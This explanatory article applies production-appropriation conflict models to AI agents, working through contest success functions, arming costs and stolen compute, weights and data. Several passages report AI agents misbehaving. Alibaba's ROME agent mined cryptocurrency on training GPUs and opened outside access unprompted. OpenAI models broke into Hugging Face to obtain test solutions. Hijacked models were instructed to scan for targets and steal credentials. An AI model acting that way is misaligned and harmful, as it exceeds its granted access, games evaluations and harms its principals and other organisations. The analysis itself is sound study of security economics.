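# How AI agents would change the parameters of production-appropriation models

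## What is a production-appropriation model, and which of its parameters could AI agents change?

A production-appropriation model is an economic model of parties who can obtain goods by producing them or by appropriation, which means taking goods that others hold or produce. Each party has limited resources, so putting more into weapons, guards or walls leaves less for production. Economists use the model to work out how much each party arms, how much the parties produce in total, and who ends up with the output when no outside authority enforces property rights.

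Economists have mostly applied these models to states, tribes and insurgents. AI agents face a similar choice, since they can use computing power to do useful work or to break into someone else's systems. The models' results depend on a few parameters, such as the resources needed to produce fighting power and the strength of defence, and several of these would plausibly have different values for AI agents.

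### Origins

Textbook economics mostly assumes that property rights are perfectly secure and take no resources to enforce. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) name the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo as the first to model the choice between producing and appropriating, in a 1954 book. Haavelmo wanted to explain why some regions are rich and others poor. According to *main research areas*, the University of Oslo's overview of his work, he thought that neither natural resources nor skill could account for the gap. Although his statistical work shaped economics, almost no one read his model of appropriation.

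The present literature began in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman returned to the subject. Caruso's *A Survey of Theoretical Economic Models of Conflict* breaks Hirshleifer's framework into four equations, which describe how a party splits its resources, how much is produced in total, how arms translate into success, and how much income each party receives. In 1992, Stergios Skaperdas used a similar set-up to ask when two parties with no enforcer above them would leave each other alone. Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares* (1995) then separated offensive weapons from fortifications, so that a party could invest in defence without also gaining the means to attack.

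G (for "guns") stands for arming, the resources a party puts into the capacity to take or defend instead of into production. For a software agent, these would mostly be compute (processing time), tools and access to systems.

### How arms turn into winnings

A contest success function is the formula that turns each side's arming into its chance of winning or, on another reading, its share of the prize. Most of the literature uses the ratio form:

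p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

Here p1 is side 1's chance of winning, and side 2's chance is 1 − p1. If both sides arm equally, each has a one-half chance. The exponent m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly an advantage in arming raises the chance of winning. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) identifies this case with the Lanchester equations of military combat.

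Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who call m "effectiveness", report a derivation in which each side's performance equals its arming multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factor follows a particular distribution, the ratio form results, and a higher m, or greater decisiveness, means that luck matters less. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

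The difference form, also called the logistic form, depends on the gap between the two sides' arms:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G2 − G1)))

The constant k plays roughly the same role as m. Under the difference form, a side with 20 units of arms against 10 has the same odds as a side with 60 against 50, whereas under the ratio form the first side has a much larger advantage. An unarmed side loses everything to a rival with any arms under the ratio form, but under the difference form with k = 0.02 it still wins 27% of the time against 50 units. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay fully effective, and the difference form suited places with refuges, poor information, and victors who tire or get distracted. The choice between them depends more on judgement than on data. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates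 of these functions when they wrote.

Both forms treat the two sides alike. An asymmetric form can favour one of them:

p1 = φG1^m / (φG1^m + (1 − φ)G2^m)

The parameter φ, between 0 and 1, is side 1's chance of winning when both sides hold equal arms. A value above one half usually describes a defender with strong walls. Grossman and Kim express the same idea through offence effectiveness, θ, which is how much one unit of attack counts against one unit of defence. An owner with defences h, facing an attacker with weapons z, keeps the fraction h / (h + θz) of what it holds. If θ is 2, the owner needs two units of defence for every unit of attack to keep half. If θ is one half, equal spending lets the owner keep two thirds, as in the asymmetric form with φ = 2/3 and m = 1.

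### The basic model with two agents

The basic model assumes anarchy, meaning that no outside authority enforces property rights or agreements. The parties can still make promises, but as Skaperdas points out, they have to enforce those promises themselves, and their power to do so ultimately rests on the threat of force. The model also assumes that each party acts as a single decision-maker, cares only about its own material payoff, and is indifferent to risk, so it values a 50% chance of getting 100 the same as a certain 50.

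Take two identical agents, each with resources R. Agent 1 puts G1 into arms and the other R − G1 into production, where one unit of resources makes one unit of goods. Agent 2 does likewise. All output is open to contest, so the goods go into a common pot of 2R − G1 − G2, and agent 1 receives

V1 = p1 × (2R − G1 − G2).

One more unit of arms raises agent 1's share p1. It also shrinks the pot by one unit, of which agent 1 would have received the fraction p1. Agent 1 therefore arms up to the point where the rise in its share, multiplied by the whole pot, just equals p1. Under the ratio form, when both agents hold the same amount G, one more unit raises the share by m/(4G). The pot is then 2(R − G) and each share is one half, so the condition reads

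m/(4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2.

This rearranges to m(R − G) = G, and hence

G = mR / (1 + m), with R / (1 + m) left for each agent to consume.

With R = 100 and m = 1, each agent puts 50 into arms and consumes 50. Under secure property, where owners keep what they hold and nobody finds it worthwhile to attack, each would produce and consume 100. Arming uses up half of the possible output, even if the agents never fight.

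Two agents who both see this still cannot simply stop arming. If neither arms, an agent that makes a single unit of arms takes the entire pot of 199. Small amounts of arming are also unstable. At m = 1 the best reply to a rival's arming G2 is √(200 × G2) − G2, so the best reply to 2 is 18, the best reply to 18 is 42, and the best reply to 42 is just under 50. The escalation ends when both agents reach 50, where each gets 50. An agent that then cuts its arms to 40 gets 48.9, and one that raises them to 60 gets 49.1. Both would gain from mutual disarmament, but each would gain still more by arming while the other disarmed, and under anarchy only the victim can punish cheating.

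Higher decisiveness makes matters worse. At m = 0.5 each agent arms with 33 and consumes 67; at m = 2 the figures swap.

A richer agent may consume no more than a poorer one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each agent arms in proportion to the two agents' average endowment. If agent 1 has 120 and agent 2 has 80, with m still at 1, both still arm with 50 and consume 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose from neglecting production, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into the contest. The result holds only while the gap is moderate. At m = 1, once one side has more than three times the other's resources, the poorer side spends everything on arms and still ends up with less. Consumption may also be unequal when the two sides' contributions to production complement each other.

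A more productive agent can end up with less, because it gives up more output for every unit of arms and so arms less. Suppose two agents each have 100 units of resources, and agent 1 can turn each unit into four goods while agent 2 can turn it into only one. At m = 1, agent 1 puts about 42 units into arms and agent 2 about 83. Agent 2 then receives two thirds of the output, about 167 goods, and agent 1 receives about 83. With secure property, agent 1 would have had 400 goods and agent 2 would have had 100. Skaperdas cautions against reading this result literally, because the less productive side need not be the stronger one under more general production technologies. He still expects gains in productivity to tend to reduce a party's power.

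All of these results depend on the ratio form, in which the first unit of arms against an unarmed rival wins everything. Under the difference form, that unit raises the chance of winning only slightly, and peace becomes possible. In the basic model with the difference form, an agent's best response to an unarmed rival is to hold no arms if k is at most 1/R. For R = 100, this limit is k = 0.01, at which an advantage of 50 units of arms gives a 62% chance of winning. Above the limit, each agent holds R − 1/k units of arms, which is 50 when k = 0.02 and 75 when k = 0.04.

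Greater wealth can therefore start an arms race. If R doubles to 200 while k stays at 0.01, agents who were unarmed each put 100 into arms and consume no more than before. Caruso reports a related result by Hugh Neary, in which two parties leave each other alone when total wealth is very low, contrary to the common intuition that scarcity breeds conflict.

Under the difference form, one side may also choose to make no effort. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two parties compete for a fixed prize worth 400 to one and 100 to the other, with k = 0.04. The first commits about 66 units of effort and the second none, yet the second still keeps 7% of the prize. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* gives a full solution of the difference-form contest. It finds that the equilibrium is one of four types (peace, submission, insurgency or war) and that advances in weaponry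 more often drive conflict than resolve it.

### Armed settlement, open conflict and deterrence

So far it has made no difference whether the agents fight over the pot or divide it by agreement, because an agent indifferent to risk values a 50% chance of 100 goods the same as a certain 50 goods. The difference matters once fighting itself causes losses.

In Skaperdas's account, the parties first choose how much to arm and produce, then negotiate over the output, each knowing what a fight would probably bring. If they agree, each consumes its share; if not, they fight and the winner takes all. Both must agree to settle, but either can start a war alone.

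The most direct reason to settle is that fighting destroys part of the prize. Let d be the share destroyed. In the numerical example, the pot is 100 and each agent wins half the time. If d is 0.2, a fight is worth 40 to each agent, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements they would accept. An agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its consumption values a 50% chance of winning 100 the same as a certain 25, so it would accept a poor settlement to avoid the gamble. Skaperdas adds that a winner can end up with an unbalanced bundle, such as conquered land without the people to farm it, whereas a negotiated division would have left both sides with a usable mix.

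A peaceful division of this kind is an armed settlement, in which both sides stay armed and their shares reflect what fighting would bring. The agents in the example still hold 50 units of arms each and save only the part of the pot that a fight would have destroyed. How much they arm also depends on the bargaining rule. A party has reason to arm more if it expects a stronger threat to win it a better share, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that the rules of division and the parties' shared norms are crucial to the level of arming.

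In open conflict, the parties actually fight. Economists traditionally explain this by misperception, irrationality or private information. For example, a side that overrates its own strength may refuse every offer its opponent would be willing to make. Garfinkel and Skaperdas emphasise a different cause, which can operate even when everyone is rational and well informed. Winning today can weaken a rival for years, so a party that gives the future enough weight may fight now. Economists usually measure that weight with the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much an agent values the next period relative to this one. A patient agent has a high δ and a low discount rate.

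A party deters others when its defences make an attack unprofitable, so that they neither attack nor extract a share under threat. It still spends resources on defence, but it keeps what it owns. Grossman and Kim's model, in which parties choose defences first and attackers then respond, has a deterrence equilibrium where both sides build fortifications and neither builds offensive weapons.

The absence of fighting is therefore weak evidence that property is secure. Predation, in which some agents live wholly or partly by taking from others, can go on without a battle. In the example with unequal productivity, the skilled agent may hand over most of what it makes every period because it knows it would probably lose a fight. Caruso quotes Skaperdas's point, from a 1992 paper, that cooperation "can be consistent with domination of one party over another".

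### When anarchy breaks down

In the basic model, anarchy is wasteful but lasts indefinitely, with two armed equals facing each other. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, treats anarchy as a spontaneous order that survives only under two conditions. Decisiveness must be low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and incomes must exceed a viability minimum, the least a party needs to carry on. If either condition fails, anarchy can give way to hierarchy, in which one side dominates, or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy. Hirshleifer (2009), in the reprinted *Anarchy and its breakdown*, illustrates amorphy with fish in the open sea, whose food moves around too much for any of them to try to defend a territory. Miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush were instead in anarchy, because a claim stays in place and someone can hold it.

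A calculation much simpler than Hirshleifer's model shows why decisiveness, m, matters. In it, two sides fight repeatedly over their resource base, and each puts the same fraction of its base into arms. After every round, the ratio of their holdings is the previous ratio raised to the power m. If the sides start with 110 and 90, the ratio is 1.22. When m is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.11 and then 1.05, so the two sides move back towards equality. When m is 2, it rises to 1.49, 2.23 and 4.98, and after a fourth round the side that began slightly ahead holds 96% of the total. The turning point in this calculation is m = 1. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) puts it at some value above 1 in Hirshleifer's model.

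The viability condition follows from the basic model, in which each agent consumes R/(1 + m). If R = 100 and each agent needs at least 40, two equal agents can both survive only if m is at most 1.5. At higher values of m, arming leaves at least one of them with too little to continue.

Hausken disputes how general the breakdown result is. Hirshleifer treats each side as one actor, but a side may have many members, each of whom would prefer that the others did the fighting. When the model includes this collective action problem, Hausken finds that the mix of fighting and production remains stable at values of m above one, although it becomes easier to disrupt as m rises. Free riding presumably helps by limiting the effort each side can put into fighting. If so, anarchy is more fragile between groups with stronger internal discipline.

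### Software agents as contestants

A software agent is a program built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. The program connects the model's output to tools, so the agent can run code, query websites, send messages or make payments, then read the results and choose its next step. It usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal.

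The basic model applies to AI agents with little change. R might be 100 hours of processing time on a rented machine. The agent can spend those hours writing software that somebody will pay for, or searching another agent's systems for weaknesses and monitoring its own. Consumption is whatever output the agent or its principal gets to keep. The derivation requires only that the agent's choices consistently favour a higher payoff, not that it enjoys the output, and the preference can come from instructions, training or both.

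Another parameter, the secure share σ, measures how far a setting departs from anarchy. It is the fraction of an agent's output that others cannot contest because an outside authority protects it. In the basic model σ is 0, and when it is 1, agents have no reason to arm. It also matters whether the prize is rival. Only one party at a time can use a rival good, such as a chip or a kilowatt-hour, while many can use a nonrival good, such as a file or a method, at once. The basic model includes only rival goods.

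The table lists what could differ if the contestants were software agents. These changes are conjectures based on general features of software, and two of them could either raise or lower the parameter.

| Parameter | In the basic model | Conjectured change with software agents |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | Rival goods only | Partly nonrival, since much of what agents hold is data and code |
| Fighting cost (c): resources needed to field one unit of fighting power | 1 | Lower, because another copy of a program costs little beyond the compute to run it |
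| Decisiveness (m) | 1 in the numerical example | Higher, if copies of one program perform alike and luck matters less |
| Offence effectiveness (θ) | No separate defence | Higher if automated search favours attackers; lower if defenders find and repair the same flaws first |
| Timing | Both sides arm at once | Raids that finish before the victim can respond |
| Destroyed share (d) | 0 | Low, because fighting kills nobody and owners can restore copies |
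| Discount factor (δ) | One period only | Higher, because programs do not age; lower for an agent that exists only for one task |
| Binding agreements | None | More of them, if code can carry out a promise automatically |
| Secure share (σ) | 0 | Above 0 wherever human law protects the principal's property |
| Respect for property | None | Some, if training instils it |

Deciding who counts as a contestant is harder than assessing any single parameter. If agents do only what their principals want, the contest is between the principals, and the agents are part of their arms. Agents that hold their own budgets and choose how to use them are contestants themselves. A thousand copies working for one principal might behave as the single actor that Hirshleifer assumed if each pursues the common payoff, or as Hausken's group with internal conflict if each pursues its own.

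## What would AI agents have that is worth taking?

In the basic model the prize is a pot of goods, and whatever one agent takes, the other loses. A software agent may control computing time, files, passwords and a list of customers, usually on behalf of a principal who legally owns them. A thief can take some of these away but can only copy others.

| Prize | Rival? | Storable? | What a taker needs |
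|---|---|---|---|
| Compute time | Yes | No; an idle hour is gone | A login or key to a running machine, which stays in someone else's building |
| Energy | Yes | Only in batteries or fuel, at a cost | A physical connection, or control of a machine that draws the power |
| Money, prepaid credit, cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes | An instruction the bank or provider accepts and does not reverse; for cryptocurrency, the secret key |
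| Credentials (passwords, access keys) | No | Until the owner changes them | A copy |
| Data | No | Yes, though some data goes stale | A copy |
| Model weights | No | Yes | A copy, and chips able to run it |
| Customers and tasks | Yes | Tasks no, a customer's loyalty partly | The customer's consent, or control of the account the customer deals with |

### Compute, energy and money

Compute time comes closest to the goods in the basic model, because two programs cannot use the same second of the same processor. A program running on someone else's machine also uses the owner's electricity.

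Criminals already steal compute by hijacking companies' paid access to language models, then using or reselling it. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) quotes researchers who calculated that the worst case would cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. They added that an attacker who uses up the victim's quota can lock the victim out of its own models, as one would expect with a rival good. Actual bills have since exceeded that estimate. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings by Google and its security firm Mandiant of charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

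Thieves of AI access gain much less than their victims lose. Jet Night, a service that Google believes can profit only by using stolen keys, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing the Financial Times, reports discounts of up to 97% on underground markets. At that discount, a million dollars' worth of access would bring the thief $30,000. If the victim pays the bill, part of the difference becomes revenue for the cloud provider, so the economy loses less than the victim does.

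Some attackers gain nothing directly. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a practice that the security company CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting, in which the attacker generates AI usage only to inflate the victim's bill. In a one-period model, an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to do this. Over several periods, the agent could benefit if the bill leaves a rival with less to spend on the next contest.

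A thief cannot save stolen compute, but can use it to mine cryptocurrency, which can be kept or spent. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team at Alibaba, describes an agent model called ROME that diverted compute in this way. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it consistent with mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, then compared the alert times with its logs and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors assigned to training, and in one instance it had opened a connection that gave an outside machine access. No prompt had asked for either, and the tasks did not require them.

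In its account of the incident, the team does not report how much capacity was diverted or who would have received the coins. It describes the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under training, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent wanted money. The incident resembles embezzlement more than robbery, because the agent already had the use of the processors and took from its own principal.

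### Prizes that the owner keeps

A thief who copies a password leaves the owner with the original. The copy is valuable only for the access it gives, which the owner can end by changing the password. Thieves therefore collect credentials in bulk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* mentions a criminal server built to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. According to SecurityBrief US, average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled during 2026.

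Data is harder to make worthless after a theft. The basic model has no place for a copied file, because it treats the taker's gain and the owner's loss as the same number. They have to be two. Let L be the owner's loss when a rival succeeds in taking its output, and T the taker's gain, both as fractions of what that output is worth to the owner. If agent 1 arms with G1 and produces R − G1, its payoff becomes

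V1 = (1 − L × p2) × (R − G1) + T × p1 × (R − G2).

The first term is what agent 1 can expect to keep of its own output, and the second is what it can expect to gain from its rival's. With L = T = 1, the formula reduces to the basic model.

Take m = 1 and two identical agents with equal arms G. One more unit of arms costs an agent 1 − L/2 of its own output. It also improves the agent's odds of keeping its files and of copying the rival's, which is worth (L + T)(R − G)/(4G). Setting the two equal gives

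G = R(L + T) / (4 − L + T).

With R = 100, the results are as follows.

| Type of prize | Owner's loss (L) | Taker's gain (T) | Arms per agent | Each agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival good | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| File whose owner loses nothing when others have it | 0 | 1 | 20 | 120 |
| File valuable only while exclusive | 1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

In the second row, the agents end up better off than the 100 they would each have under secure property without sharing, because each keeps the 80 it produced and has an even chance of copying the other's 80. They would do better still under open publication, which would give each of them 200. In the third row, the agents arm less than they would over a rival good but still end up poorer, because most of what a successful raid takes from the owner is lost to both agents.

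The row that applies depends on how the owner earns money from the file. A company that uses its maintenance records only to run its own machines loses little if a stranger reads them. A company that sells access to a database may lose its buyers. Buyers are rival, because each subscription goes to one seller or another, so much of the fighting over nonrival files is indirectly over customers.

The formula leaves out the possibility that an owner decides not to make the file at all, because its agents choose only between producing and arming. Suppose a dataset costs 60 to compile and would earn 100 if it stayed exclusive. If there is a 60% chance that someone will copy it, and a copy would destroy 80% of the income, the owner can expect to earn only 52. That is less than the cost, so the owner does not compile the dataset and there is nothing to copy. Patents and copyright exist to solve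 this problem for human inventors and authors, but they also keep others from using things that already exist.

A thief can also profit by threatening the owner with a loss, even if the file is useless to anyone else. Infosecurity Magazine reports that extortionists stole companies' AI models, prompts and source code in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid. A victim should be willing to pay up to L, but paying gives it little assurance that the files will stay private, because the thief can keep a copy.

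Agents have also taken data themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

### Stealing skill

A robber can take a carpenter's earnings and tools, but not the carpenter's skill. To keep profiting from that skill, the robber has to leave the carpenter alive and working, and come back for a share.

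A model's skill lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The research organisation RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they result from large investments in data, algorithms and compute, and a thief can use them directly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The thief would still need chips to run it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone with the weights and the chips can alter the model and remove its safeguards, while the company behind a closed model controls what its users can do.

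In the earlier example of unequal productivity, agent 1 was four times as productive as agent 2 but ended up with 83 goods to its rival's 167. If agent 2 copies agent 1's weights, and with them its skill, both make four goods per unit, both put 50 units into arms, and each ends up with 200 goods. Agent 1 is better off after the theft because its rival, now equally productive, arms less. This result holds only while the agents consume what they make. If agent 1 sold a skill that few others had, the copy would lower the price it could charge, and agent 1 might not have paid to train the model in the first place.

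RAND's 2024 report on weight security identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Google's 2026 extortion cases show that criminals steal models, although the largest documented transfers of skill have not involved weights.

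A model's answers can be worth taking because a developer can use them to train a weaker model, a method called distillation. Google Cloud says that distillation has legitimate uses, but describes distilling its Gemini models without permission as a form of intellectual property theft. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic had already said that three of those companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. These figures come from the accusers. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied similar accusations earlier in the year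 and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

Distillation makes a model's skill hard to keep exclusive, because anyone who sells its answers also sells material for training a competitor. This weakens the incentive to develop new models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* says that such attacks could give rivals valuable capabilities without the full cost of developing them.

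Two things limit how much a thief gains from stealing skill. First, some developers publish their weights, so stolen weights are worth only as much as their advantage over the free ones. CBS News reports that Moonshot AI, one of the accused companies, claims its published model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. Second, access to a model does not give a thief possession of it. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, describes how outsiders gained access in 2026 to a restricted Anthropic model. A developer can close an account on its own servers but cannot recall a copy of the weights from someone else's.

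### Loot that becomes fighting power

Resources are cumulative when what a side wins in one contest strengthens it in the next. Land strengthens a conqueror slowly, because it yields nothing until people have farmed it and brought in a harvest. Captured machinery has to be moved, repaired and staffed before it is useful. Seized compute runs whatever program the taker loads, so within minutes it can be doing paid work or searching for the next victim.

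An early win matters more when loot can be turned into arms. In a simple example, two sides start with 100 units of compute each, and each raid moves 20 units from the loser to the winner until one side has all 200. Side A wins the first raid and leads by 120 to 80. If neither side can turn loot into arms, each has a 50% chance of winning every later raid, and A has a 60% chance of ending up with everything. If both sides instead put the same fraction of their current holdings into arms and fight under the ratio form, A's chance rises to 75% when m is 1 and to 83% when m is 2. If A also wins the second raid, its chance is 70% when loot can't be turned into arms, 91% when it can and m is 1, and 97% when m is 2.

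Attackers have begun to use stolen compute in this way. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack program that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy AI server. The program instructed the hijacked model to scan for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the case shows what the operators intended but is little evidence of how well the attack would have worked. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* reports that the attacker went further in an intrusion that Mandiant investigated, searching the victim's databases for more credentials, requesting a larger allowance of graphics processors in the victim's name and running its own AI system on them at the victim's expense. LB.ua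 adds that cheap access gives criminals a financial advantage over victims, who pay full price for the same tools to defend themselves.

An intruder can use stolen computing power only as long as its access lasts. The processors stay in a building that the owner or the cloud provider controls, and either can cancel a key or switch off a machine, so an intruder is much easier to remove than an army that has taken a province. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked the keys. In the CrowdStrike case that Shivam describes, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service throttled it.

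To sustain a campaign, an attacker who relies on remote access has to hijack new machines faster than it loses old ones. If each hijacked machine leads to an average of 1.5 others before its owner shuts the intruder out, the tenth round of break-ins yields about 58 machines for every one at the start. If each leads to only 0.8 others, the tenth round yields about one machine for every ten at the start, and the campaign dies out. Shutting the intruder out does not recover coins it has already mined or weights it has already copied, and an attacker with its own chips can keep running those weights.

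## What does near-free copying do to the cost of attack?

An army has to recruit, train and feed every soldier separately, while a developer trains a program once and makes each later copy just by duplicating a file. But a copy has to run on a processor to do anything, and the thousandth copy uses as much compute per hour as the first.

The fighting cost c, per unit of fighting power, can therefore be broken down. If training costs F, duplicating costs e and running a copy for the length of the fight costs r, then each of n copies costs

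c = F/n + e + r.

As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero, and since e is already tiny, c settles at about r. An agent with 100 hours of processing time could run one copy for all 100 hours or a thousand copies for six minutes each. The thousand copies would finish sooner but would have no more compute in total, so compute still limits fighting power.

### Compute as fighting power

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much additional compute helps AI models attack a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps to capture. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a chart of steps completed against tokens used. Older models such as GPT-4o soon stop making progress, while Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber are still completing further steps at a fast rate beyond a million tokens. An attacker with a weak model therefore gains little by running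 it for longer. The newest models also complete more steps with the same number of tokens, which amounts to a lower c.

Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concludes from AISI's results that an owner has to spend more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them. Read literally, this describes a contest with unlimited decisiveness, in which the bigger spender always wins. The test results leave more room for luck, since a later version of Mythos Preview captured the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI also describes its test networks as small and undefended, with the model starting from inside.

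Agents can also switch compute from one use to another quickly. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be solving a test. A rival can count tanks, but from outside, a data centre running attacks may look much like one serving customers. In the basic model at m = 1, an agent that sees its rival holding 2 units of arms would respond with 18, while an agent that cannot see its rival's arms has to plan for 50. A promise to disarm is also hard to check, because the same processors can be used for attacks or for legitimate work.

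Arming for a fight ordinarily means giving up production in advance. An agent that can redirect its compute within minutes can keep producing at full capacity until it decides to attack, so it can pose a threat while giving up almost no output. Knowledge of a rival's systems takes longer to build, which somewhat limits how suddenly an agent can become dangerous.

### Cheaper fighting for both sides, or for one

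In the basic model, each unit of arming bought one unit of fighting power. With a fighting cost c, an agent that puts G into arms fields G/c fighters, and the ratio form becomes

p1 = (G1/c1)^m / ((G1/c1)^m + (G2/c2)^m).

If both sides have the same cost per fighter, c, it cancels out, and each agent still spends mR/(1 + m) on fighting, which is 50 when R = 100 and m = 1. If c falls from 1 to 0.01, each side fields 5,000 fighters instead of 50, but each still consumes 50 and property is as secure as before.

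The result changes if only one side's cost falls. At m = 1, each agent's best spending equals the pot multiplied by its rival's share. The two shares add up to one, so total spending equals the pot, and the 200 units of resources divide into 100 for arms and 100 for output. Substituting the spending rule into the formula for p1 gives

(p1/p2)² = c2/c1.

A hundredfold cost advantage therefore gives the cheaper side odds of ten to one. With about 909 fighters for a spend of about 9, against 91 fighters for a spend of about 91, it takes about 91% of the output.

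Each side consumes as much as it produces, 91 for the cheaper side and 9 for the weaker, so on balance neither takes from the other. The weaker side is poor because it spends nearly everything on arms. Even the cheaper side would be better off under secure property, where it would consume 100. With lower decisiveness, the cheaper side can gain from anarchy. At m = 0.5, the same cost advantage gives it 82% of a total output of 133, or about 110.

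Both sides' costs would fall equally if they could rent the same model at the same price, but not if one side had sole access to a better model or paid less for compute. Criminals have one such advantage, because stolen AI access sells at discounts of up to 97%. A side paying 3% of the normal price would have odds of nearly six to one and would take about 85% of the output.

The neutral result also depends on the ratio form. Under the difference form, cheaper fighters widen the gap between the same two budgets. Suppose two sides spend 20 and 10 on arms and k is 0.04. When c is 1, the gap is 10 fighters and the larger side wins 60% of the time. When c is 0.1, the same budgets field 200 and 100, the gap is 100, and the larger side wins 98% of the time. A small difference in spending now decides the contest, so each side has more reason to outspend the other. In the basic model with the difference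 form, each agent spends R − c/k on arms, or nothing if that is negative. With R = 100 and k = 0.01:

| Fighting cost (c) | Each agent spends on arms | Each agent consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 |

Two agents who were at peace when fighters were expensive end up spending almost everything on arms once fighters are cheap. Hirshleifer's example of peace over a fixed prize of 100, with k at 0.04, is just as fragile, because any fall in c would give both sides a reason to arm. In such contests, a lower c works like a reduction in luck. Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* finds that at most one contestant is active when luck matters a great deal, and that some contestants choose their effort at random when it matters little.

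Hirshleifer linked the difference form to refuges and poor information, both of which are common on computer networks. Fighting that takes few resources may be harmful even when everyone is able to do it.

### Which targets become worth attacking

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives an attacker's expected payoff as b(1 − p) − a, where a is the cost of an attack, b is the benefit if it succeeds and p is the chance that the defender blocks it. Attacking loses money on average once p exceeds 1 − a/b. If an attack costs $1,000 and a successful one is worth $10,000, the defender has to block more than 90% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable. If the cost falls to $10, the defender has to block more than 99.9%.

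*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites an estimated cost of $100,000 a month for the human attackers in some ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. The paper calls the figure questionable but estimates that it could cover a team of ten. If such a group attacks ten companies a month, each attempt costs $10,000.

Automated attempts cost much less. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on AISI's simulated network completed 22 of the 32 steps in around ten hours, for about $80. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts one run of a research prototype at about $0.70 and adds that small open models could bring this to zero. That would remove the model provider's fee, but somebody would still have to pay for the machine.

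| Type of attempt | Cost per attempt | Break-even prize if 1 in 10 succeeds | Break-even prize if 1 in 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human group | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Ten-hour automated run | $80 | $800 | $80,000 |
| Short automated run | $0.70 | $7 | $700 |

The rows describe different amounts of work, and the automated costs leave out collecting the money and the risk of arrest. The saving per hour of work may be small. Bowley equates the ten-hour run with about six hours of human work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests $30,000 a year for a Russian specialist, which puts six hours at about $90. But an attacker with enough money can rent the compute to do the work of ten thousand specialists for an afternoon, when nobody could hire that many people.

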